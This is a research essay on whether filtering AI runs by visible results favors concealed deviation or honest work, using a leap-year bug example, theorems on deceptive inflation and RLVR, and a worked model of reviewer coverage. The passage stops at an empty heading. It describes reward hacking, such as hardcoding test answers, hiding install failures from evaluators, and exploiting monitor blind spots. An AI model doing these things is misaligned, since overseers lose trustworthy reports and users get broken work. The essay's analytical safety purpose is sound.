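# Does Filtering AI Behavior by Outcomes Favor Concealed Deviation or Genuine Task Performance?

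## What an outcome filter is and what selection needs

An outcome filter is any procedure that keeps, rewards or copies an AI system's runs based only on their visible results. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final answer. Developers use outcome filters at several stages of building an AI system because a program can often check a result in seconds, while a person might need an hour to work out how the system reached it. The filter has no information about the steps in a run, so it passes any run whose result looks right. If the filter's choices feed back into the system, the behavior in those runs can become more common later.

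### One bug, four kinds of run

A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own, might be asked to repair a date function that miscounts the days in leap years. When the agent finishes, automatic tests call the function with a handful of dates and compare the answers with the correct ones. The filter receives only whether the tests passed or failed.

Real training tasks look much like this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company trained its large language model Beam, explains how to make them from the history of existing software projects. The developers take a project as it was just before a programmer's change, and an agent writes tests for that change. The tests must fail on the old code and pass after the change.

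The agent's runs on the leap-year bug fall into four kinds.

| Kind of run | What the agent does | Tests | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | Corrects the leap-year rule | Pass | Keeps the run |
| Honest failure | Tries to correct the rule and gets it wrong | Fail | Drops the run |
| Exposed deviation | Deletes the failing test from its own copy of the project, while the grader uses another copy | Fail | Drops the run |
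| Concealed deviation | Leaves the rule broken and writes in the right answers for the dates it expects in the tests | Pass | Keeps the run |

A deviation is a run that departs from what the task-giver wanted, whether or not the AI intends it. A concealed deviation is one whose visible result looks like success. "Concealed" describes only the result, so the written-in dates are a concealed deviation even if a comment in the code explains them. An agent also produces a concealed deviation if it misreads the bug report, repairs the function for 2024 alone, and passes because no test covers any other year. Genuine performance is a run that passes because the agent did the task as intended.

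The proxy reward is the score available to the filter, in this case the test result. The true reward is the score that a perfect judge of the task would give. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls the true reward an idealization, since developers can only approximate it with imperfect measures such as independent tests or expert review. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A standard example is writing in the expected answers, which Reflection AI lists together with changing the tests and exploiting weaknesses in the grading software.

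### Where the filters act

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it that training adjusts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good work and adjust the weights to make it more likely to produce similar text. The essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes a model as containing several characters, some rude and some helpful. Fine-tuning on helpful examples pushes the model toward the helpful characters but may not erase the rude ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples to copy. The model attempts a task, usually several times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the lower-scoring ones less likely.

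Outcome filters enter both methods. Fine-tuning requires examples, and one easy source is the model's own successful work. Reflection AI had an earlier version of its model attempt a subset of the training tasks, filtered the runs for correctness and quality, and used the remainder as examples. Because it included quality, that filter used more than the result alone. In our case, the developer would let the agent try to fix the leap-year bug fifty times and fine-tune on the runs that passed, including any that passed by writing in the answers.

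In reinforcement learning, the filter is the score. Training can produce so many runs that people can inspect only a small share of them. Beam's training, for example, produced more than 100 million runs in four weeks.

Selection can also act outside the weights. Many agents carry a stored prompt or memory file from one task to the next, and developers, or the agents themselves, keep the notes that seemed to work. Wahi describes a production system in which another model judged an AI system's explanations of its decisions. One revision of the prompt, without any retraining, raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had added vocabulary the judge favored, but the system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

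### What selection needs

Whether a filter changes an AI system over time depends on three conditions that biologists know from natural selection: variation, unequal success and inheritance. The Price equation puts them in one line. As *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) explains, it splits the change in a population's average trait into a part that comes from the link between the trait and reproductive success, and a part that comes from changes in transmission:

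Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of descendants, a bar marks an average, and Δz in the last term is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The covariance is zero if everyone has the same trait or if the trait makes no difference to success. For an AI system, "descendants" means the influence a run has on later runs.

Selection needs variation. A language model chooses each next piece of text partly by chance, so the same agent facing the same bug produces different runs. But chance rarely produces some behaviors. Reflection AI wanted Beam to decline factual questions that it could not answer, but the early model almost never declined, so reinforcement learning had almost no refusals to reinforce. The company first had to fine-tune the model on examples, about two thirds of which were refusals to guess. Similarly, a filter cannot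 make a deviation such as hardcoding the test answers more common if no run ever tries it.

**Unequal pass rates.** The pass rate is the share of runs of one kind that the filter accepts. Kinds must be defined by the approach to the task, such as attempting the repair or writing in answers, because grouping runs by their results would make every pass rate zero or one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the agent's runs begin by reproducing the bug and half start editing at once, and that 60% of the first group pass and 30% of the second. Out of 100 runs, the filter keeps 30 from the first group and 15 from the second. If the kept runs set the proportions for the next round, two thirds of the new runs will begin by reproducing the bug. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) gives the same rule for two competing lineages, where each lineage's next share is its number of offspring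 divided by the whole population. If the pass rates were equal, the shares would stay at one half.

Selection depends more on differences between scores than on their accuracy. Wahi describes an evaluator that adds the same undeserved bonus to every output. All its scores are wrong, but they rank the outputs correctly, so selecting by them does no systematic harm. Equal scores give no basis for selection, so when Reflection AI assembled the questions for teaching Beam to decline, it sampled sixteen responses to each candidate question and discarded the question if all sixteen earned the same reward.

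The company also wrote the process down as an equation, borrowing from population genetics. Let π be the share of runs that show some behavior, and L its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). Then

dL/dt ≈ 2c · g · π(1 − π)

where c is a constant for the learning speed of the training recipe and g is the reward advantage of the behavior over its alternatives, in standard deviations. Behaviors with a positive g spread, those with a negative g shrink, and those near zero stay at about the level they had before reinforcement learning began. The factor π(1 − π) is the variation requirement again. It is tiny when hardly any run shows the behavior, so even a profitable trick starts slowly.

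Reflection AI fitted the constant on one training run and used a companion equation for the reward to predict gains across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best result among several tries. The equation for behaviors also correctly predicted whether certain bad habits would grow or shrink when the company changed the reward. But these habits are matters of style, such as needless formatting, which are easy to measure in a few dozen samples. π is much harder to estimate for a deviation that no grader detects.

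Other work reaches the same general form, so selection is more than a loose metaphor for what happens to a model in training. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives "replicator-like dynamics", the standard mathematics of competing types, for reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

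**Inheritance.** Later runs inherit from earlier ones through the model's weights or stored text. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) calls such a line of descent a lineage, and counts as one either the deployed copies of a model family or the successive versions of an agent's configuration. If nothing persists, selection stops after one step. For example, a developer may have an agent produce ten patches and submit the one with the best score, a method known as best-of-n. That choice can select a concealed deviation as well as any training run can, but it won't affect later patches unless the developer also saves something from the winner.

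Inheritance in AI systems is also less clean than in the textbook account, because a model's weights can carry traits that the filter's operator did not mean to pass on. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini model, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both came largely from the teacher, the model that had written the fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but deleting the prompts from the data did not. The researchers could not say which features of the remaining data carried the trait. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which a teacher's intentions passed to a student model even after the experimenters had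 removed every case of the teacher acting on them. So a developer who removes bad runs from the training data may not remove the traits that produced them.

### Concealment as an effect and as an aim

Concealment can be an effect, meaning that the result of a deviation looks fine, or an aim, meaning that the AI tries to hide what it did. The analogy with mimicry depends on this distinction, because a harmless fly that looks like a wasp has no plan to fool birds. In the leap-year case, one agent writes in the expected answers because that is a quick way to make a failing test pass. Another works out that the grader will never read the code, writes in the answers for that reason, and disguises them as a lookup table. Both agents pass, and a filter that receives only the test result treats them identically, so it can favor the effect without favoring the aim. Wahi points out that keeping high-scoring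 outputs can be enough to concentrate a system on its evaluator's mistakes, even if nothing in the procedure represents those mistakes.

Behavior is generally a poor guide to aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

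A filter could also favor the aim if having it raised the pass rate. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) restates a common view that rewarding a behavior also strengthens whatever motivation produced it. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about how to earn reward is more likely to prevail over unreflective habits when the training tasks are more varied, presumably because the reasoning fits every kind of task while a habit fits only one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason for doubt about the most worrying case, an AI that behaves well in training only to serve some later goal. Such an AI needs an extra piece of reasoning ("do this only while it helps my goal"), which might fade because training may never use it.

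These are arguments and toy models. The nearest thing to a test is a study by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, summarized in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Their models learned to hack rewards consistently on programming problems, but wider misbehavior appeared only in some models and some runs. The result bears on the question only indirectly, because wider misbehavior is not the same as an aim to hide. It does show that training can make a rewarded trick common without reliably causing wider misbehavior.

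Reflection AI treated the effects of Beam's actions separately from the model's aims. It penalized Beam for what the submitted code did. It also monitored the model's reasoning text for signs of an intention to hack, but did not use that text in the reward.

### Checks that look past the result

Most developers look beyond the result at some point and also check the code, the reasoning or the sequence of actions. A check's oversight coverage is the share of runs it examines. Its detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of deviations in those runs that it catches. If a reviewer examines 20 of an agent's 100 runs and flags three of the four deviations in them, coverage is 20% and the detection rate is 75%.

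A blind spot is a kind of deviation that a check misses systematically, not by chance. An average detection rate doesn't show the difference. One reviewer might miss a quarter of all deviations through tiredness, while another catches every kind except one that makes up a quarter of the cases. Both detect 75%, but the first will eventually flag any kind that keeps recurring, while the second will always miss the same one. Wahi warns that such a gap can be too rare to show in a judge's measured accuracy and still come to dominate the system that developers optimize against that judge. Adding more judges helps only if they do not share the gap.

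During Beam's training, a model acting as judge reviewed software runs that had passed their tests, but it received only the final patch. If an agent copied the original programmer's fix from the project's later history, the patch would be good, and the judge could not detect the copying from the patch alone. Reflection AI instead prevented this kind of copying by removing the later history from the projects before training.

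How the developer handles flagged runs also matters. Screening drops them from the training data, while a penalty keeps them but lowers their score. Reflection AI used a penalty that removed a flagged run's credit for correctness, so the run received the same reward as a failed run of equal length. The company also had to revise the judge's instructions during training as the model found new hacks.

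The question is whether concealed deviation or genuine performance becomes more common when developers select an AI system's runs by their visible results, and how much oversight it takes to change the answer.

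## The two arguments and the condition that decides between them

The argument that outcome filters favor concealed deviation takes five steps:

1. The filter receives the visible result of each run and nothing else.
2. Some deviations produce a result that looks like success.
3. The filter keeps those deviations and drops the ones whose results look wrong.
4. Later runs inherit from the runs that the filter kept.
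5. Therefore, deviations that look like success spread.

Steps 1 to 4 describe common practice. In the terms of *Alignment by Socialization*, a filter amounts to a reward frequency, which is how often each action earns a reward in each situation. It doesn't record who judged the action or by what standard. Developers often put an agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment, where a program checks only whether the agent completed the task. Completing the task earns the reward in every situation, including those where a person would have wanted the agent to stop. Selection also continues after training, when a customer gives the next job to the AI instance that completed the last one.

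Step 5 does not follow from the other four. They show that concealed deviations do better than exposed ones, but they do not compare concealed deviations with genuine performance, which also passes the filter.

As an invented example, suppose that 60 of an agent's 100 runs on the leap-year bug try to repair the rule, 20 write in the expected answers, and 20 delete the failing test from the agent's own copy. If 70% of the repairs, 70% of the write-ins, and none of the deletions pass, the filter keeps 42 repairs and 14 write-ins. Write-ins rise from 20% of all runs to 25% of the kept ones, and repairs rise from 60% to 75%. Both shares grow because the deletions are gone, and there are still three repairs for every write-in. A filter that can't distinguish between two kinds of run favors neither, so the next round won't systematically change that ratio. The shares may drift by chance, but they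 are as likely to drift toward honest work as away from it.

So the argument also has to assume that the concealed deviation passes more often than an honest attempt or takes less effort. If 90% of write-ins and 70% of repairs passed, write-ins would make up more than half of the runs after five rounds. If the rates were swapped, write-ins would fall to about 9%.

The time and effort an approach takes matter only if they change what the filter keeps. A human contractor might write in the answers to save an afternoon, but training does not in itself reward saving time. However, some training programs subtract reward for long answers or cut off runs at a time limit, and a fixed computing budget allows more short runs than long ones. Each of these gives the quicker approach an advantage.

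The extra premise can hold without any deception. For example, an agent might be able to finish its task only by overwriting a colleague's file, when it ought to stop and ask. A sandbox that scores completion rewards the agent if it overwrites the file and gives it nothing if it stops. Deviation passes more often here because the program checks for a finished task, which the right behavior doesn't produce.

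### When the best-looking run is not the best run

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the selection argument its strongest mathematical form. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs, a program learns to predict their preferences, and training maximizes the predicted score. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, such as a log of the agent's commands. She forms a belief about the rest and judges the log by the average value of the runs that might have produced it.

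Every run therefore has a true return, which is what it is worth to the evaluator, and an apparent return, which is what she thinks it is worth based on the log. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, training with unlimited comparisons favors the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest average apparent return. This is because two runs with identical logs get identical scores, so the score cannot depend on anything the log leaves out.

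The two values differ because the evaluator does not know the agent's exact policy. If she did, and reasoned perfectly about the environment, her average judgment would be right even without a log. But in the model, her beliefs stay the same while the agent changes.

In their main example, an agent must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA successfully earns another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a suffix to the CUDA command, and if it hides a failure that way, the evaluator would want to deduct a further r points.

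A log that mentions only the driver is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped there or may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Let p_hide be the probability that the evaluator gives to the hidden failure. To her, the ambiguous log is worth 1 − p_hide(5 + r) on average, while a log with a visible error is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than admitting it whenever

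p_hide < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so suppressing errors stops being advantageous only when the evaluator is more than 83% sure that there is a hidden failure behind a silent log. If the installation succeeds half the time and she thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not, the three sensible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
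| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install both and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install both and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The evaluator would be best off with the honest log, but training favors the suppressed one. The agent that suppresses errors still tries to do the job, so hiding is an addition to honest work in this case and doesn't replace it. For a success probability p, the apparent advantage of suppression over honest logging is

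(1 − p) · [5 − p_hide(5 + r)]

The advantage includes the factor 1 − p because the suffix changes the log only when the installation fails. The advantage is 1 point in the example, but it would be 0.2 points for an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and zero for one that never fails. Because p does not appear in the threshold, a learner that fully maximizes its score will still hide its failures, even when it is more reliable and gains less by hiding them.

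Lang and colleagues generalize the example by defining deceptive inflation and overjustification, neither of which requires an intention to deceive. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

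Theorem 4.5 concerns cases where the best-looking policy does not have the highest true return and the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent return. In these cases, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. This follows because apparent return minus true return always equals overestimation minus underestimation. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for the best-looking policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

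A more suspicious evaluator may not solve the problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the driver, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point, but because it also leaves a silent log, she values it at −4.4. The agent instead learns to attempt the installation with full logging, because a visible failure looks better to her than a silent log. It no longer hides failures, but its true return is −2.5.

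In another example, the concealed deviation is skipping the work. The agent must install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a mathematics package whose installer prints a message only when something goes wrong. A successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt, and a failed one leaves an error, so an ordinary attempt can never look better than skipping the job. Training favors skipping if the evaluator tends to take a silent log as a sign of success, and otherwise favors a long, detailed log that she would rather not read.

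When Lang and colleagues simulated the CUDA example, the learned behavior switched exactly where the formula predicted. The simulation had seven states and an artificial evaluator, so it confirms the algebra but can't show whether a language model would discover the suffix. They also tried to correct the learner by giving it an accurate model of what the evaluator could see and believe. The corrected version chose well in three of the four cases where standard training had chosen badly, though they attribute one of the three to luck. It still suppressed errors in the case shown in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the suffix, so the evaluator's comparisons contain no information about which of the two she prefers.

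The theorem does not cover cases where the truly best policy also looks best, and it gives no estimate of how common such cases are. It also describes the end point of unlimited optimization, but real training stops earlier.

### Why honest work is often the easier way to pass

Someone who expects filtering by outcomes to favor honest work can accept the theorem and still argue that the best way to look successful is usually to succeed. Developers design tests so that a correct solution passes. A real repair of the leap-year rule gives the right answer for every date, whereas a write-in works only for the dates that the agent guessed. If the tests use ten dates and the agent has a 90% chance of guessing each one, independently, the write-in passes 35% of the time. With fifty dates, it passes about once in 200 attempts, while the real repair still passes every time.

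People sometimes express this reply by saying that honest work is "cheap", which can mean that it often passes the filter, takes less effort, or is common at the start of training. These properties have different effects.

Filtering by outcomes favors whichever passes more often, genuine work or concealed deviation. Effort matters only if the filter penalizes it, and that penalty can favor either one. A real fix for a leap-year bug may be a single line, shorter than any list of hardcoded answers. But if the task is to design a reliable payment system, a program that just prints "payment accepted" takes far less work than a real system.

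Honest work gains time by being common at the start of training, because rare shortcuts spread slowly at first. A language model has learned from human text and often from examples of good work, so it may attempt most tasks in the ordinary way before reinforcement learning begins. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* stresses exploration, the range of behaviors and motives the model tries in training, because selection needs variation. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines starting points and illustrates "rich-get-richer" effects in a simple model of training. Under the equation that Reflection AI used for the spread of behaviors in Beam, a shortcut that appears in one run out of a thousand gains log-odds about 250 times more slowly than one with the same reward advantage that appears in half of the runs.

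A shortcut that starts out rare but passes more often than the honest approach will still become dominant if training lasts long enough and nothing else changes. But the model usually gets better at the honest approach too. If honest attempts become reliable before the shortcut becomes common, the honest approach can keep its early lead.

### A proof that rewarding answers can improve reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the reply and reports measurements on trained models that support it. A model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program gives a reward based only on the answer. Reasoning counts as correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning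 does, and p the share of responses with correct reasoning.

The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model answer the same question many times. Each response receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then in a large group

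μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Correct reasoning earns α on average and faulty reasoning earns β. Subtracting μ from each gives the average advantages:

Correct reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

Faulty reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

As long as the group contains both right and wrong answers, σ is positive and the signs of the average advantages depend only on α − β. If α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and faulty reasoning a negative one, so training makes correct reasoning more common. This is Theorem 1 in Wen and colleagues' paper.

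The result holds even if most of the rewarded answers come from faulty reasoning. Suppose 20 of 100 responses have correct reasoning and 80 don't, with α at 80% and β at 30%. The program rewards 16 responses from the first group and 24 from the second, so responses with correct reasoning make up 40% of those rewarded, compared with 20% of the total. Their average advantage is about +0.82, while the average for responses with faulty reasoning is about −0.20.

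The theorem counters the five-step argument because it describes a filter that improves reasoning without having any information about it. But it assumes that α exceeds β, which is what the two sides dispute. Wen and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a model picks up strong habits of logic during pretraining, the early stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. They acknowledge that untrained reasoning often reaches the right answer by accident, and that even a strong base model falls well short of the ideal in which α is 1 and β is 0.

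A further difficulty is that β averages over every kind of faulty reasoning. Suppose that 78 of the 80 faulty responses are merely muddled and 28% of them reach the right answer, while the other 2 use a shortcut that always reaches it. The average is still about 30%, well below α. If the pass rates stay fixed and each type's share of the rewarded responses becomes its share of all responses in the next round, the shares change as follows.

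| Round | Correct reasoning | Muddled reasoning | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| After 4 rounds | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| After 11 rounds | 46% | 0% | 54% |

In the first four rounds, training mostly removes the muddled responses, which makes it look as if the model is learning to reason. Once those responses are gone, the shortcut competes only with correct reasoning. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because β has risen above α after a few rounds and the condition no longer holds. But predicting the outcome of training from the theorem requires comparing correct reasoning with the best shortcut the model can find, not with the average bad response. The early rise in correct reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how training will end.

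The invented example also leaves out improvement during training. Wen and colleagues expect training to raise α and lower β, which would widen the gap in favor of correct reasoning. But training may also improve shortcuts, and the proof does not show that honest reasoning must improve faster.

### When shortcuts pass more often

The same formulas apply to coding agents if α is the pass rate of honest attempts and β is the pass rate of shortcuts. When shortcuts pass more often, α − β is negative and both signs reverse. Training then makes honest attempts less common, even though the filter and the training method are unchanged.

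Suppose nine in ten runs are honest attempts and the tests are weak enough for a shortcut to pass 60% of the time. Honest attempts pass 95% of the time on an easy task and 10% of the time on a hard one.

| Task | Average advantage of an honest attempt | Average advantage of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.13 | −1.13 |
| Hard | −0.14 | +1.26 |

The numbers for the shortcut are larger because it is rare, so each example of it lies further from the group's average. The reversal requires both a hard task and a weak test. If the hard task had thorough tests and the shortcut passed once in a hundred attempts, honest work, with its 10% pass rate, would still slowly become more common.

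Real training mixes easy and hard tasks. A model that used one approach everywhere would move toward whichever did better overall, but a model that can recognize hard tasks may learn to work honestly on easy ones and take shortcuts on hard ones. Its results on easy tasks would then be weak evidence of how it behaves on hard ones.

A more flexible approach can beat plain honesty even on easy tasks. An agent could attempt the real repair, check whether it worked, and write in the answers only if it had failed. If honest attempts pass with probability h and the shortcut with probability s, this agent passes with probability

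h + (1 − h)s

It gains (1 − h)s over an agent that accepts its failures. With the figures above, the gain is 54 percentage points on the hard task and 3 on the easy one. The CUDA example works the same way, because suppressing errors helped only when the installation failed. In both cases, the gain from deviating shrinks as the agent gets better at the task, and it disappears only if the agent never fails.

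The fallback has drawbacks that can cancel a small gain. The agent has to recognize when its repair has failed. If it wrongly abandoned one good repair in ten on the easy task and used the shortcut instead, its pass rate would be 94.2%, slightly below the 95% of the agent that never deviates. Checking the repair also takes time, which matters if the filter penalizes slow work. A deviation that passes the tests may still lose its reward if someone examines more than the result.

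The two arguments disagree mainly about how much the average scores of concealed deviation and genuine performance differ. Concealed deviation becomes more common relative to genuine performance when the filter gives it a higher average score, counting any drawbacks that affect the score. How common each kind is at the start determines how long the change takes and whether training ends first. The reply is strongest where the model is already good at the task and the tests are hard to satisfy in any other way. The selection argument is strongest at the edge of the model's ability, where honest attempts often fail. Developers have reason to train there because a model learns nothing more from tasks it always solves.

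### Why the same behavior can have different motives

*Physics of RL* starts from the behavioral selection model, which explains why a filter can favor one kind of behavior without determining the motive behind it. The model treats an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it promotes cause training to strengthen it. Motives are cognitive patterns, and training acts on them only through their effects.

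Several agents could write the same correct repair of the leap-year rule for different reasons. One wants a high score, and a correct repair is the surest way to get it. Another needs a high score so that people will deploy it and it can later pursue a goal of its own. A third has no general aim, only useful habits, such as reproducing a bug before changing any code. All three earn the same reward, but they might behave very differently in a situation that never came up in training.

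An agent that wants to do what the user asked would also earn the same reward if the tests measure what the user asked for. If the tests are flawed, it earns less than an agent that exploits the flaw, so selecting for reward can favor other motives over the intended one.

Redwood Research describes the pursuit of reward as one of a family of motives that fit the training process as well as any motive can, but considers it far from certain that such motives will arise. Developers can also make the motive they want fit training better. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw is acceptable, so a model that exploits it is still following instructions. Training can then reward the exploit without working against the motive to follow instructions.

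When motives earn equal rewards, other factors determine which one the model develops. Its training data may make some motives more likely from the start. A single general motive could be simpler to store than thousands of separate habits, but a habit may produce an answer faster than reasoning from a goal. These factors favor different motives, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh them against each other.

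### What varied training might favor

One influence that developers control directly is the variety of the training tasks. The toy model in *Physics of RL*, where variety helps reasoning about reward to prevail over habits, shows how this might work. If q is the chance of a reward-seeking run, meaning one in which the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning, the expected reward on a task is

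q × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − q) × (local skill)

where each skill is the average reward of that kind of run. Local skill comes from habits that work on one task but may not carry over to the next. Both skills can improve until they earn the full reward, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it.

On a single task, reward-seeking can win out over local habits in two ways. It may start with a higher average reward and spread before the local habits catch up, or it may start level with them and improve faster. If the local habits improve quickly enough, reward-seeking stays rare even if it had the higher average reward at the start.

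Adding tasks can change which behavior dominates because learning on one task can carry over to another. In the clearest case that *Physics of RL* considers, reward-seeking carries over well and local skill hardly at all. Each new task then strengthens reward-seeking on all the tasks, while each local skill must develop separately. Above a certain number of tasks, called the critical diversity, reward-seeking dominates. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher this number is, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with up to 10,000 unequal tasks gave the same general pattern, but the post adjusted their scale, so the exact task counts mean little.

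The result depends heavily on what the model assumes carries over between tasks. Readers of the post raised two relevant objections. The first is that reasoning about reward may depend on task-specific skill, since knowing what a grader rewards is little use to an agent that cannot program. Training might then do better to improve that skill and skip the extra reasoning. The second is that arithmetic and most methods of careful reasoning also help on many kinds of task, so general usefulness is not special to reward-seeking.

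The second objection matters for concealed deviation because "work out what the user wants and do it" is also a strategy that applies to every task. Variety in the tasks would therefore favor it over narrow habits, just as it favors reward-seeking. Which of these two general strategies is favored again depends on their pass rates, and reward-seeking has the advantage only on tasks where what scores best differs from what the user wants. When doing the job properly is the best way to score, a reward-seeker will do that too.

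In December 2026, Apollo Research and coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research gave the idea more rigorous support with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures. The framework leads to a similar prediction: for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The team tested the framework itself on several training setups and models, while the toy model had no such tests.

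Evidence on whether ordinary training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader and another authority called for different behavior. The later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model cannot show which part of the training made the difference. To test the prediction about variety directly, researchers could train copies of the same model on different numbers of tasks, with the same total computing, and compare how often each one sides with its grader.

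## How much oversight changes the winner: a worked model

The pass rates compared so far apply only if nobody looks past the result. A reviewer who reads some of the runs lowers the effective pass rate of deviations. This section uses a small model to estimate how many runs the reviewer must read before honest work passes more often than deviation. The model uses invented rates for illustration and is not a published result.

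Suppose a coding agent produces two kinds of runs. Honest runs attempt the task as intended and pass the tests at a rate pH. Deviant runs write in the answers and pass at a rate pD. A reviewer reads a share c of the runs, called the oversight coverage (this c is not the learning-speed constant in Reflection AI's equation). Among these runs, the reviewer flags deviant ones with probability r, the detection rate, and honest ones with probability f, the false-alarm rate. The developer drops every flagged run and fine-tunes the model on the remaining runs that passed. Each kind's share of these training runs becomes its share of the next round.

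An honest run survives both the tests and the review with probability pH(1 − c·f), and a deviant run with probability pD(1 − c·r). Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of deviant to honest runs by

pD(1 − c·r) / [pH(1 − c·f)]

### Break-even coverage

Deviation spreads if this multiplier is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for c gives the break-even coverage:

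c* = (pD − pH) / (r·pD − f·pH)

The numerator is deviant runs' lead on the tests alone. The denominator is how much full coverage would cut that lead.

Suppose 95% of deviant runs and 35% of honest runs pass a task, and a reviewer catches 80% of the deviations in the runs they read and never flags an honest run. Out of 100 runs of each kind, 95 deviant runs and 35 honest runs pass, so the reviewer must remove 60 deviant runs to leave equal numbers. To catch 60, the reviewer must read 75 of the 95 deviant runs that passed, or 79%. This percentage changes sharply with the difficulty of the task.

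| Honest pass rate | Break-even coverage | Multiplier at full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 35% | 79% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 112% (impossible) | 1.90 |

On the hardest task, dropping flagged runs is not enough to favor honest work. Even if the reviewer reads every run, 19 of every 100 deviant runs survive, compared with 10 of every 100 honest ones. The developer would need a reviewer who catches about 90% of deviations, or a task on which honest work passes more often.

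False alarms raise the break-even coverage. On the middle task, it rises from 79% to 83% if the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the honest runs it reads, and to 87% if the reviewer wrongly flags 20%.

Coverage below break-even still slows the spread. If 1% of runs on the middle task are deviant at the start, the share reaches about 60% after five rounds without checks, but only about 10% if half the runs are checked. Even with those checks, the ratio of deviant to non-deviant runs grows by 63% a round, and the deviant share reaches 57% after ten rounds. A developer who stopped measuring after five rounds could easily conclude that the checks had deviation under control.

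The same boundary appears in a model of reinforcement learning with unreliable graders. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, define J as the pass rate of correct answers minus the pass rate of incorrect ones. For p, the share of incorrect answers, they derive

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As with α − β in the theorem by Wen and colleagues, the sign of J sets the direction of training, so grading errors that leave J above zero affect how long learning takes but not where it ends. Training a small language model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards reproduced the boundary at zero. In the terms used above, J equals pH(1 − c·f) − pD(1 − c·r), which is zero exactly at break-even coverage.

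In the fine-tuning model, the ratio grows by the same factor every round, but in the equation from Rad and colleagues, as in Reflection AI's, a rare behavior spreads slowly. For the same J/σ, the log-odds move about 25 times more slowly when 1% of answers are incorrect than when half are. The five-round figures therefore describe repeated fine-tuning on filtered runs, and reinforcement learning could take much longer to reach the same shares.

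### Deviations that are easy or hard to see

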